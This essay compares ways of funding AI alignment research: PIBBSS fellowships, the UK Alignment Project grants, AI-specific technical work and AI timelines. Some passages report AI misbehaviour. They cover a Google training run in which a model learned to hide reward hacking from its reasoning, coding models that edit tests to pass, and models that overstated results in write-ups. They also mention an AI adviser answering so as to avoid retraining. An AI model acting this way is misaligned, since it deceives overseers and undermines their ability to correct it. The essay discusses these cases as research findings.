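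PIBBSS estimated in its Manifund application that one extra fellow costs about $30,000, including a $9,000 stipend at the usual $3,000 a month. An average based on the 2025 grants is higher. It is about $73,000 per fellow if Open Philanthropy's money paid only for the 23 or so fellows of 2025, and about $39,000 if it also paid for 20 more in summer 2026.

The $30,000 excludes most permanent staff costs, and none of these figures include mentors' time, which is scarce in AI safety. The averages also exclude other donors' contributions, and the 2024 round alone had four funders.

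A funder would care more about the cost of each researcher gained. If an extra fellow costs $30,000 and the programme makes a real difference to 12 in 20, as the organisers believed it did in 2022, each of those people costs $50,000. If only one fellow in four ends up doing AI safety research because of the programme, each researcher gained costs $120,000. Nobody has published the figures needed to choose between these estimates.

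### The move towards interpretability

Ryan Kidd gave PIBBSS $25,000. Kidd works at MATS, a ten-week training programme in which most participants join established lines of AI safety research. Kidd valued PIBBSS for supporting "weird ideas" that might matter if alignment turns out to be harder than expected, but worried that it was turning to mainstream interpretability. One reader doubted that such ideas would help even if alignment does prove harder, because developers would probably use easier methods anyway.

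The project lists support Kidd's impression of a shift. In 2023, 2 of the 18 fellows studied how neural networks learn or represent information, compared with 5 of the 12 in 2024. These counts rest on short project descriptions, and some of the projects were purely mathematical. The organisation has since added other programmes with a similar focus. PrincInt advertised two-year posts in Toronto on the mathematics of interpretability, and it runs a six-week residency in applied mathematics.

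Ammann, who had stepped down as leader by then, replied to Kidd that the change was deliberate. After two years Ammann wasn't entirely happy with the concrete research. Many theoretical ideas had seemed compelling but hadn't produced useful results, because nothing forced the researchers to make testable predictions. Ammann wanted roughly 10 to 15% of each cohort to do experimental machine learning, and would worry about the programme losing its spirit if the share rose above 20%. Lucas Teixeira, the research director, also preferred quick experiments on current models but didn't think the whole fellowship should follow that preference.

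Ammann's reasons are good. Miller's institute in Michigan never produced the theory it sought, and regular contact with experiments might have shown sooner which hypotheses were worth keeping. But language models are much easier to experiment on than courts or ecosystems, so a programme that requires quick tests will tend to end up studying AI, whatever its founders intended. Funding may have had the same effect, since Kidd noted that the large funders had moved towards applied work and that interpretability might be easier to fund.

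The general framing seems to bring some people into AI-specific work. Clarke is one example. A more prominent one is Adam Shai, a neuroscientist and PIBBSS affiliate who founded Simplex to study the internal workings of language models using a mathematical theory of prediction. Recruitment of this kind is much closer to hiring people from other disciplines for AI research than to building a general science.

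Fellows have also mostly applied ideas from the natural and social sciences to AI, rather than the reverse. One exception was a project begun in the 2022 round that used reinforcement learning to model how learning changes as people develop, and led to a paper at a cognitive science conference. No project on the 2023 or 2024 lists tested a result about AI on a firm, a court or a state.

### Did the social scientists stay?

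Few of the fellows were social scientists. In 2022 about three of the 20 were, two economists and a computational social scientist. Ammann and Nešić wrote that most of the 2023 work concerned natural systems, because they had made more progress with researchers such as neuroscientists and evolutionary theorists. In 2024 only Aron Vallinder's project, on how cooperation evolves among language models, drew mainly on the study of social behaviour.

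The retrospectives don't break careers down by discipline, so they can't show whether social scientists stayed as often as physicists and mathematicians. Weil stayed, and now combines a university post with a fellowship at the Institute for Law & AI. PrincInt's home page also quotes an economist who credits the fellowship with publishable and policy-relevant work, but this is weak evidence because organisations choose their testimonials.

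Even full records for 2022 would be weak evidence of whether retention differs by discipline, because the cohort had only three social scientists. If each fellow had a 50% chance of staying, whatever their field, there would be a 1 in 8 chance that all three stayed and a 1 in 8 chance that none did. PrincInt would have to combine several years of records, and probably recruit far more social scientists, to tell whether disciplines differ.

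The shortage matters because a general science of alignment needs people who know institutions well. Neuroscientists and mathematicians can help show what happens inside a model, but they are no better equipped than AI researchers to explain why an education ministry's test scores stop measuring what pupils know.

### The missing comparison group

People who apply to an AI safety fellowship are already curious about the subject, and the selectors look for those likely to do well in it, so some fellows would have moved into the field anyway. Gavin Leech of Arb Research wrote that impressive newcomers to AI safety often turn out to have come through PIBBSS. Leech disclosed having helped with admissions, but even an impartial observer would mostly notice the fellows who succeeded.

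Rejected applicants would make a reasonable comparison group, especially those who passed the first stage and narrowly missed a place. PrincInt could look up what fellows and these applicants were doing two years later. If 50% of fellows and 35% of the narrowly rejected applicants worked on AI safety, the programme's effect would be at most about 15 percentage points, since even those applicants are probably a little weaker or less committed than the fellows.

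That would measure the effect of the fellowship but not of its framing, because a stipend and a good mentor might attract the same people however the programme was described. Programmes with a narrower subject also attract people from other fields. GovAI's *Winter Fellowship 2025 Wrap Up* (2025) describes fellows from a variety of disciplines who spent three months on AI governance. ERA's *Our Summer 2025 Fellows* (2025) includes a Harvard physicist who studies ants, cells and centipedes and came to work on safety frameworks for AI companies. PIBBSS also had an ant researcher in 2023, but ERA's example shows that a programme can recruit someone with that background without a general framing.

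A cheap experiment could separate the two effects. PrincInt could send its usual general call to half of a list of university departments, and send the other half a call built around specific AI problems, like the UK Alignment Project's. Both calls would offer the same pay and mentors. PrincInt would then compare how many people applied from each field and how many were strong candidates. If the general call brought in many more good political scientists, that would be the first solid evidence for the bet.

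### Cuts to American social science

American social scientists may now be easier to recruit. *Where to even begin?* (Haldane, 2026) reports, citing the magazine *Science*, that the National Science Foundation's directorate for social, behavioural and economic sciences made 91 new grants in the 2026 fiscal year, compared with about 800 in a usual year. More than 30 subject areas, including sociology and anthropology, got none.

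A sociologist who has lost a grant has more reason to consider three months in London or Cape Town, so future calls may attract more of the people PIBBSS has struggled to reach. But some of them will mainly want the money, which makes it harder to tell who applied because of the framing. Three months' pay also can't replace a grant that supports a research group for years, so many may leave once they find steadier work.

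In the United States, the cuts have made an AI safety grant for research on institutions more likely to pay for work that would otherwise not happen. If the cuts last, fewer young researchers will train in these subjects, and a general science of alignment will have less new social science to draw on.

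## The UK Alignment Project: recruiting outside disciplines for AI-specific questions

For the UK Alignment Project, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, wrote a list of questions about AI, sorted them by discipline, and offered grants to economists, mathematicians, cognitive scientists and others who could help answer them. PIBBSS, by contrast, recruits people first and then helps them find a question. The project is the middle option between a general science and ordinary AI-specific work.

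### The 2019 call for social scientists

Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell made the case for this kind of recruiting in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), when they worked at OpenAI. They argued that because developers train AI systems on people's judgements, even flawless machine learning will reproduce the mistakes if those judgements are bad. Finding out how well people judge, and what would help them, takes careful experiments on people, which most AI safety researchers had no training in running.

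Their main example was debate, a training method that Irving had helped propose in 2018. Two AI systems argue for different answers, a person who knows less than they do picks the winner, and training rewards the winning system. The method works only if honesty is the best way to win. Irving and Askell suspected that this depends on whether the judge's ability is above some threshold. A good enough judge would see through false arguments and reach better verdicts than without the debate, while a weaker judge would reward whichever debater was best at exploiting the judge's biases. Nobody knew whether people were good enough judges.

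AI systems in 2019 couldn't debate in ordinary language, so Irving and Askell proposed that people play both debaters and the judge. In their prototype, the two debaters saw a photo of a cat or a dog. The judge saw only the rectangles they drew on it and, at the end, one pixel revealed by each debater. The honest debater usually won by narrowing the disagreement to smaller and smaller areas until one pixel could settle it. But these were informal games, and the judge could spoil them by giving each debater 15 seconds to name details. People find it hard to lie fluently at that speed, but an AI might not. Problems like this were one reason Irving and Askell wanted experienced experimenters, and they announced that OpenAI was hiring full-time social science researchers.

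At OpenAI, Beth Barnes then ran debates between people about physics problems. Irving told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours in 2026 that Barnes fixed several flaws in the rules but got stuck on one. A dishonest debater could give an argument so long and complicated that neither side knew where the error was, and then ask why, if there was an error, the opponent couldn't point to it. Irving says this problem, known as "obfuscated arguments", still has no good solution.

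The result is good evidence for the middle option. Experiments on people exposed a weakness in an AI training method that tests on AI systems might still not have found, since Irving says models lose accuracy after a few turns of debate. But few people followed the example. *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, a proposal by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues for a 2026 workshop, says that cognitive science has so far had a limited role in how companies develop the most advanced AI systems.

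### The fund and its first round

UK AISI, where Irving was by then chief scientist, launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with just over £15 million. New partners later raised the total to more than £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. Other backers include public bodies in Britain, Canada and Australia, philanthropic funders such as Schmidt Sciences, and companies such as Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. Grants range from £50,000 to £1 million, and some teams also get free computing. *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* welcomes researchers "who may have never considered this topic before".

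CIFAR's *Fonds d’alignement demande de propositions* (2025), a call for proposals from a Canadian partner, lists the agenda's eleven areas. Five are mainly theoretical: information theory and cryptography, complexity theory, economic and game theory, probabilistic methods, and learning theory. Cognitive science is the sixth. The other five are closer to existing AI safety research. They include interpretability, benchmark design, and AI control, which means limiting the harm a misaligned system can do.

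UK AISI received over 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60, about 7% of applications. Shortlisted applicants spent about four weeks improving their proposals with a "research sponsor" before a separate panel assessed them. If the 60 projects used the full £27 million, the average grant was around £450,000.

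Much of the work funded by the new partners probably would not have been funded otherwise. Before they joined, Irving wrote that the team had about 100 very promising applications and was £13–17 million short. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says that the company's grant did not influence the selection and only increased the number of vetted projects that could go ahead. Some of those teams might have found money elsewhere, but few other funders were offering grants of this size for alignment theory.

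OpenAI funds outsiders as well as its own alignment researchers because, it says, companies have an advantage in work that needs their best models and a lot of computing power, but not in much of the conceptual and theoretical work. It also wants research that would still matter if today's main methods stop working on more capable systems. Irving used to think that most useful safety research belonged inside AI companies, but *Reflections on AISI* calls this "a bad take" and blames groupthink, among other things, for the narrow range of strategies the companies pursue.

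### A question for economists

Each problem in the agenda comes with a summary, the reason it matters, several smaller problems and a reading list. One of the smaller problems in UK AISI's *Economic Theory and Game Theory* starts from a 2015 theorem by the economist Gabriel Carroll. In his model, an employer knows one way to do a job, but the worker may know others. Carroll showed that paying the worker a fixed share of the output guarantees the employer the most, whatever those other ways are.

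Suppose the known method produces output worth 100 and costs the worker effort worth 16. With a 40% share, the worker gains 40 − 16 = 24 by using it, and will switch only to a method that gives them at least as much. For a 40% share to be worth at least 24, output must be at least 60, so the employer keeps at least 60% of 60, which is 36.

| Worker's share | Worker's gain from the known method | Lowest possible output | Least the employer keeps |
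|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 20 | 16 |
| 40% | 24 | 60 | 36 |
| 60% | 44 | 73 | 29 |

In this example 40% is the best share, and by Carroll's theorem no more complicated contract guarantees the employer more. But UK AISI points out that the theorem assumes the agent can't do anything that severely harms the principal. Suppose the worker discovers a gamble that takes no effort and is equally likely to produce 200 or destroy 10,000. The worker gets 80 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. That averages 40, which is more than 24, so the worker takes the gamble, and the employer loses 4,940 on average. Fines can't fix this, because the worker could never repay such a loss, and an AI system has no money.

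UK AISI asks economists to find the best arrangement when such actions are possible and every precaution also makes the AI less useful. An economist who knows Carroll's proof can start by dropping one assumption, without learning how a language model works. But nobody pays an AI system a share of its output, so someone still has to work out what in its training or use corresponds to the contract. Earlier attempts to borrow from contract theory mostly stalled at this step.

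Another of the economic problems could also produce new economics. Economists have long studied advisers who want to mislead their clients, but they usually take the adviser's goals as fixed. A developer can retrain an AI adviser after seeing its advice, and an AI that knows this may choose its answers to avoid retraining.

### A question for cognitive scientists

UK AISI's *Cognitive Science* sets out the problem of systematic human error, with credit to Irving and Askell. The task is to train a model well on flawed ratings from people who know less than it does. Two of the smaller problems are whether it helps to give confident ratings more weight and whether it helps to pool several people's ratings.

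The best way to combine people's judgments isn't obvious even in a simple case. Suppose three people independently judge which of two answers is correct. One of them is right 90% of the time and the other two 60%. A majority vote is right only 79% of the time, so the developer would do better to use only the best rater's judgment. If people's confidence reflects how often they are right, weighting their votes by confidence brings accuracy back to 90%. If the worst raters are the most confident, weighting makes the result worse. And if all three prefer confident-sounding answers, pooling won't remove the bias, because they will make the same mistakes.

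A psychologist could test these schemes on questions with known answers, using methods from existing research on group decisions. This needs no machine learning until someone uses the ratings for training. The same agenda page also includes follow-up work on debate. Theorists have proposed new rules that avoid obfuscated arguments under certain conditions, and UK AISI wants someone to test them with people.

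### The funded projects

UK AISI chose three projects to show the range of the first round. The closest to the economics agenda is by Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, who study how rules and information affect what people do. They plan to model how an AI system adapts to its users' preferences over time, and what happens when designers decide what it remembers and forgets. Employers can't make a worker forget a conversation, so the older theory didn't need to cover this means of control. UK AISI had already cited work by Bergemann and Morris in the agenda as a likely source of useful ideas, so here the fund attracted leading experts on the theory it wanted to use.

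Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are working on the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model during training. Ordinary optimisers behave rather like a ball rolling downhill with friction, and it is hard to predict which valley it will stop in. Silverstein and a colleague designed one that conserves energy, like a ball without friction, so the time it spends in each region follows a known probability distribution. The project will test this optimiser at a larger scale and examine whether it can steer training towards aligned models. The tool clearly comes from physics, but it is too early to say whether it works for alignment.

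The third project belongs to LawZero, a non-profit founded by the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio. It is building an AI in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them, and both communicate in plain language so that people can follow. Bengio has worked in AI for decades, so the fund also supports established AI researchers.

Few results are available yet. The government announced the grants in February 2026, and UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) recommends that projects last 6 to 24 months, so some may run into 2028. One early paper, *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), credits the fund and Coefficient Giving. It studies a way of training language models, so it is evidence that the fund supports AI-specific work, but weaker evidence that researchers from other disciplines can contribute to that work.

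### No second round in 2026

UK AISI said in February that applications for the next round would open in the summer. By August, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* said, without giving a reason, that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, though the institute expected to offer other academic grants. Irving, who left for family reasons, and others from the team that ran the fund have since started a non-profit, Resolution, which may have made a second round harder to run.

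Resolution plans to employ 40 to 80 people within two years and to raise $100–150 million at first, roughly three to four times the size of the fund. Its founders want theorists from several areas in one organisation because they expect partial successes in one area to fill gaps in another. They argue that if separate groups share ideas only every six months and superintelligence arrives within a few years, there will be very few chances to combine results. This is a fair criticism of 60 scattered projects. But Resolution doesn't plan to hire early-career people who need much mentoring, so it won't replace a fund that invites newcomers.

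A single round of grants also gives an economist little reason to change fields. Two years of funding can support a paper or two, but someone who wants to train students in a new subject needs to know there will be more grants.

### What the design leaves out

Applicants have to help either stop AI systems from doing dangerous things or build systems that don't try to. A study of why test scores stop measuring what pupils know would probably be judged irrelevant unless the applicant could explain how it would improve an AI system. UK AISI remarks in its cognitive science agenda that representative democracy is a special case of its problem, presumably because voters have to supervise politicians who know more than they do, but it doesn't follow this up in any of the agenda's smaller problems. A general science would test whether a method that improves ratings of AI answers also helps voters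 to judge ministers.

UK AISI has funded some research on society through a separate scheme. UK AISI's *Grants* describes 20 projects on "systemic safety", which covers the risks that arise as AI spreads through markets, hospitals and power grids. Bergemann and Morris also intend to design institutions around AI systems. In both cases the institutions matter because AI is involved, and a discovery about institutions alone would not count as success.

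The choice of questions also reflects the interests of the people who wrote them. Debate appears throughout the economics and cognitive science pages, and Irving helped invent it. UK AISI admits in *Our priority research areas* that some areas have more detail than others largely because its own team and collaborators had worked on them. It also invites proposals on unlisted problems, but an outsider with limited time will probably choose a listed one, and the research sponsor who helps improve the proposal is likely to pull it further in that direction.

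A harder problem arises when an outsider thinks the question itself is wrong. UK AISI asks cognitive scientists to assume that each answer has a real quality, which someone could discover in principle. That is reasonable for computer code, which either runs or doesn't, but much less so for advice about abortion or a career. Voudouris and colleagues, two of whom work at UK AISI, open their workshop proposal by asking what the target of alignment should be, given that people's values vary, depend on context and change over time. They also ask how talking to AI changes those values. So some of the institute's staff recognise these questions, but they put them to a workshop, while the grants agenda mostly takes the target as given.

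Research on questions set in advance can still raise new ones. Barnes was testing whether honest debaters win, and found a problem that theorists have worked on ever since. Such discoveries are most likely when an experiment fails in a way its designers can't explain. People who think the experiment asks the wrong question are less likely to make them, because they probably won't apply for funding.

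### Do 800 applications make a general framing unnecessary?

PIBBSS is partly a bet that some researchers will come to AI safety only if it is presented as part of a broader subject. The Alignment Project asked specifically about AI and drew over 800 applications, so a broader framing clearly isn't needed to interest hundreds of institutions. But the total doesn't show how many applicants came from other disciplines, because machine learning researchers could apply too, and five of the eleven areas suited them well. Grants of up to £1 million would also attract people who would never consider a three-month fellowship, however it was framed.

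If only one applicant in ten was new to alignment, that would still be about 80 newcomers, several times the size of a PIBBSS cohort. However, applying for a grant is a much weaker commitment than completing a fellowship.

UK AISI could settle much of this from its own files. Every applicant had to choose a research area and list up to five relevant earlier publications or other outputs. The institute could count the applicants who had never published on AI, identify their disciplines, and compare their shortlisting rate with that of other applicants.

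The first round suggests that a well-written question can be enough to recruit economists and mathematicians if it uses their own vocabulary. It provides much less evidence about political scientists, sociologists, lawyers and ecologists, because none of the eleven areas is named after their disciplines. Researchers who study institutions, whom a general science would need most, would have had to work out for themselves where they fitted in.

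## AI-specific technical research as the other use of the money

The UK Alignment Project paid outsiders to work on AI questions, but a funder can also pay people who already study AI. Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP*, a call for proposals in technical AI safety, includes jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its rules) and backdoors (hidden triggers that set off bad behaviour) among its research areas. Researchers can study both on a computer. Supporters of this work say it progresses faster than research on institutions and that the world needs its results sooner.

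### What researchers can do with a model

An AI researcher can train one copy of a model with a change and one without, then ask both the same thousand questions. A small experiment of this kind may take only weeks. Matthew Clarke's result on sparse coding, for example, came out of a three-month PIBBSS fellowship. An education researcher who wants to know what a new exam does to teaching, by contrast, has to wait at least a school year and can't rerun that year with the old exam.

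Researchers can also run new tests on old AI models, but they can't run them on a government as it was in 2015. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) gives the example of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the benchmark that measures it didn't exist yet. When researchers later ran the test, the old model scored higher than all the current ones.

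Google provided a good example of a fast, informative result in October 2026. It concerns reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score through a shortcut without doing the task properly. For example, a coding model might edit the tests so that its broken program passes. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it partly to catch such shortcuts.

As Dragan and Popa (2026) describe in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Google had accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. The training run was small and not part of any product. Cheng quotes the main measurements from Google's full safety report:

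| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Hacking-related words in the reasoning | down 61% |
| Features of the answers that go with shortcuts | up 26% |
| Share of shortcuts the model didn't mention | from 11.2% to 36.4% |

To see how misleading the reasoning became, suppose the model took 1,000 shortcuts at the start and 1,260 at the end, the same 26% growth as in the telltale features. Unmentioned shortcuts would have risen from 112 to 459, while openly discussed ones would have fallen from 888 to 801. A developer who counted the openly discussed shortcuts would think the problem had shrunk by 10%, and one who counted suspicious words would think it had shrunk by 61%.

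Google also had a comparable run in which the penalty no longer took the reasoning into account, and the model's talk of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the change in the first run, though it comes from one pair of small runs. Google cites the case as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

A ministry could make the same mistake by fining teachers whose lesson plans mention drilling for the test. Teachers would soon stop mentioning it but could keep doing it. John and colleagues' general account of proxy failure predicts the direction of the effect in both cases. But Google could also measure the size of the effect and compare the result with a run without the penalty, which would be very hard to do for lesson plans.

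### What this work has not solved

Developers can learn from Google's result what to avoid, but not how to stop the shortcuts. Even at the start of training, the model's reasoning left out about one shortcut in nine, so a developer who relied on it would have missed some.

A larger problem is that good behaviour in tests may not carry over to real use. Resolution, the non-profit that Geoffrey Irving and others founded after leaving UK AISI, calls most of the AI companies' methods reactive. The methods work, but nobody has a principled account of whether or when they will fail. Developers can control what happens in training and tests, but they have much less control once a model works for weeks on a large task among real people and other AI systems. Copying the model doesn't remove this difficulty, because even a thousand copies in the same test show only how the model behaves in that test.

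The companies acknowledge that a lot remains unknown. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gives "our uncertainties about alignment" as the reason AI must not improve itself without human oversight. Anthropic has more access to its own models than any outside research group could have.

AI-specific work is clearly tractable in that researchers can answer narrow questions quickly. It is far less certain that those answers will add up to a method for aligning systems much more capable than today's. A funder comparing a fast programme with a slow one should ask how much of the whole problem each result solves, and nobody knows that for AI-specific work either.

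### How much time there may be

The best outside evidence on urgency comes from METR, an independent evaluator. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks looking at Anthropic's internal data and interviewed roughly 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. They tentatively estimated that help from AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up.

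In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed its early warning threshold already. On 10 November, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models.

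A doubling may sound modest, but Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that researchers must have sped up far more than that. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. The argument has three steps:

1. A model's capability depends on the computing power used to train it and on how good the training methods are. If only the methods are improving faster than before, they have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double overall progress.
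2. Better methods come from researchers' labour and from the computing power they use for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour has sped up, labour has to grow by the square of two to three, which is four to nine.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so by now the figure may be around ten.

Anthropic's staff informally estimate that AI speeds up their work by a factor of about twelve. This estimate is weak evidence, since people find it hard to judge how long their work would have taken without AI. Cotra calculates that if faster research produces better AI, which speeds up research again, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems improve AI systems with little human help.

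The estimate is uncertain. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks. It falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors, so outsiders can't check the reasoning behind the 80%.

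Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes that share. The post points out that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy them more computing power for experiments. It uses a model in which progress in methods is proportional to

(labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Doubling progress takes about 3.5 times as much labour if compute stays fixed, but only twice as much if compute doubles too. Tadepalli concludes that AI itself contributes less than half of the speed-up. METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute, but Tadepalli is referring to compute for experiments.

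A simpler explanation is that Anthropic may have got the same one-off benefit from reasoning models as OpenAI, but later. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist observed in late 2026, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, that OpenAI's progress had roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and that Anthropic's had doubled about a year later. If AI assistance had added a second doubling, one might expect progress in the industry's best models to have sped up twice, but it has not.

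These objections bear on how long the acceleration will last. If AI caused most of it, each better model could speed up the development of the next. If it was a one-off gain from a new training method, progress may continue at a faster but steady rate. If it came from more compute for experiments, the acceleration could continue only as long as companies have the money and chips to keep adding compute.

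*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines how well 13 of OpenAI's models predict the company's own code after pretraining alone. On a logarithmic scale, the error fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, seven times as fast. But in *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) thinks publicly known facts can explain the acceleration. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then released the improvements from that whole period at once. If so, much of the acceleration is catching up.

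Not every company reports an acceleration. Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) finds "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", though it also finds that AI has automated some components of the research while people stay involved.

Two of Google's own AI leaders nevertheless expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) soon. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, expects it within two to three years, according to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (October 2026). By AGI he means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. Shane Legg, another co-founder, gives a 65% chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028, as Digg reported in November 2026. Both have seen systems that the public hasn't, but they work at the same company and have a stake in its success, so their forecasts are not two independent pieces of evidence.

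For someone who agrees with Yudkowsky that aligning one very capable AI is by far the hardest problem, these dates are a strong argument for AI-specific work, because a programme that needs ten years to find its first law would find it too late.

The deadline is also partly a choice. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that companies agree on common limits for their models, and that no company cross a limit until it has reached a set milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. One of the measures would be pretraining loss, a model's prediction error before later training. Kaplan welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's figures, but warned that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

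A company held to a limit on pretraining loss could still build a more capable model by putting more effort into reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to write code and solve problems, because pretraining loss doesn't depend on that stage. Contract theory makes this difficulty easy to see, since Holmstrom and Milgrom's worker behaves in much the same way, neglecting whatever the bonus doesn't measure. Knowledge about institutions would be useful here even on a short deadline, but this result has been in economics journals since 1991, so a company can use it without waiting for a general science.

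### If institutions set the pace

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan take a different view of the next few years. They call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the pace of its effects will depend more on changes in how people and organisations work than on those capabilities. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume that this ends in superintelligence.

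Suppose an AI system diagnoses a disease better than most doctors. A hospital still has to decide who checks the diagnosis and who is liable for a mistake. It also has to connect the system to its records, retrain staff and persuade insurers to pay. A model twice as good next year may shorten some of these steps, but not the time a court needs to decide the first lawsuit.

METR's findings are consistent with this view. Lorica points out that much of METR's evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, and that it is uncertain how far the findings apply to messier work. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect quick progress on tasks with clear answers, and see a "growing chasm" between them and open-ended ones. Both sides would therefore predict a doubling in speed on coding problems, but they would disagree about what happens when AI has to run a whole research programme or a hospital.

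The evidence from hospitals also has little bearing on the danger that worries Cotra, because an AI company can use its own models for research without waiting for insurers or courts. Slow adoption elsewhere would delay the benefits and many of the harms, but perhaps not the development of a very capable system inside the company.

If institutions do set the pace, research on them becomes more valuable, because slow results have more time to arrive and they apply to the part of the process causing the delay. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan urge institutional reform and call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. A funder who agrees has good reason to fund hospitals, courts and regulators.

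Research on why institutions adopt AI slowly doesn't have to be combined with research on AI itself. A health economist can study how hospitals adopt new diagnostic tools, and a lawyer can study who should be liable, without a theory that also describes the inside of a language model. They will need to know what AI systems can do, just as a transport economist needs to know how fast trains are, but that is a reason for fields to cooperate. The case for a general science also requires that findings about hospitals help to explain models, or the reverse, and slow adoption is no evidence that they do.

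Time is also necessary but not sufficient. General systems theorists had decades and a permanent institute in Michigan but found no general laws of systems.

### Does AI make general theory cheaper?

A supporter of a general science could reply that the historical record is out of date, because AI can now do much of the theoretical work. In November 2026, AI helped find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. In the same month, the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum computers. The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026) reports that the startup's system found the proof on the third day of a run.

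AI did much worse when people left the question open. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. The models could spend thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models, which already knew of the human method, did better but did not fully solve the task. Kirgis and colleagues found something similar in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). Their agents did all the engineering on two unpublished research questions, but the researchers who had originally worked on those questions rejected both results.

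The difference matters a great deal for a general science of alignment, which has no precisely stated problem like the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians had written down exactly what needed proving long before any AI system tried. Jan Kulveit has a list of things that a theory of hierarchical agency should be able to express, but no formalism that expresses them. Resolution remarks that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and that current models have much less of the judgement this requires than the best human researchers.

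AI could still help by revealing sooner which attempts fail. Suppose someone proposes a definition of a company that can change what its employees want. An AI system might find within days that the definition is contradictory, or that it classifies every company as a cult. The Prague group took years over such drafts. With faster checking, a small team could try and discard dozens of definitions, and would need people mainly to propose them and recognise a good one.

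Testing a theory on institutions would remain slow. If it predicts how a ministry's exam changes in September will affect results the following summer, researchers have to wait for those results, however much computing they have. AI can help by searching decades of inspection reports and court records for cases that already fit or contradict the prediction. But historical cases rarely isolate one cause, and a researcher who has read them all can easily fit a theory to them.

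Cheaper theory also benefits AI-specific research. An AI-specific team can have a machine write a proof in the morning and test its assumptions on a small model in the afternoon. A team that studies schools can also have a machine write the proof, but it gets little help testing the assumptions. So AI probably lowers the cost of general theory, but it may lower the cost of AI-specific work by more, which would make the general programme a worse buy by comparison even as it gets cheaper.

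### Resolution's bet on theory

The largest new attempt to use AI for alignment theory is Resolution, which launched under the name Sequent. Its researchers come from UK AISI's alignment team and from Timaeus, a non-profit that applies a mathematical theory of learning to AI. They agree with advocates of a general science of alignment that current work lacks principles, but they want principles for AI systems only.

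Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base of $108 million and a further $52 million that depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing the organization needs. Coefficient Giving is the only initial funder, and the process took six weeks from the first conversation to confirmation. The sum is a little above what the founders had hoped to raise at first. They intend to spend it on salaries well above academic norms, AI systems that help with reasoning, and small and medium-sized experiments. A small part will go to researchers elsewhere.

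One goal of this research is an asymptotic guarantee, which is a proof that a way of training an AI leads to a tolerably low chance of unsafe behaviour if the training is long enough and uses enough data. Theorists have such proofs for some simple learning algorithms but not for neural networks. Resolution hopes to prove guarantees under simplifying assumptions about training, and then to bring real training as close to those assumptions as possible. It doesn't plan to prove a guarantee for neural networks themselves.

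Debate, a method in which two AI systems argue before a human judge, shows why technical research on AI alignment needs several kinds of theory. A game theorist might prove that both debaters are honest at equilibrium, when neither can do better by changing strategy. That proof would be useless if training never reached the equilibrium, and to find out whether it does, the game theorist needs someone who understands how neural networks learn.

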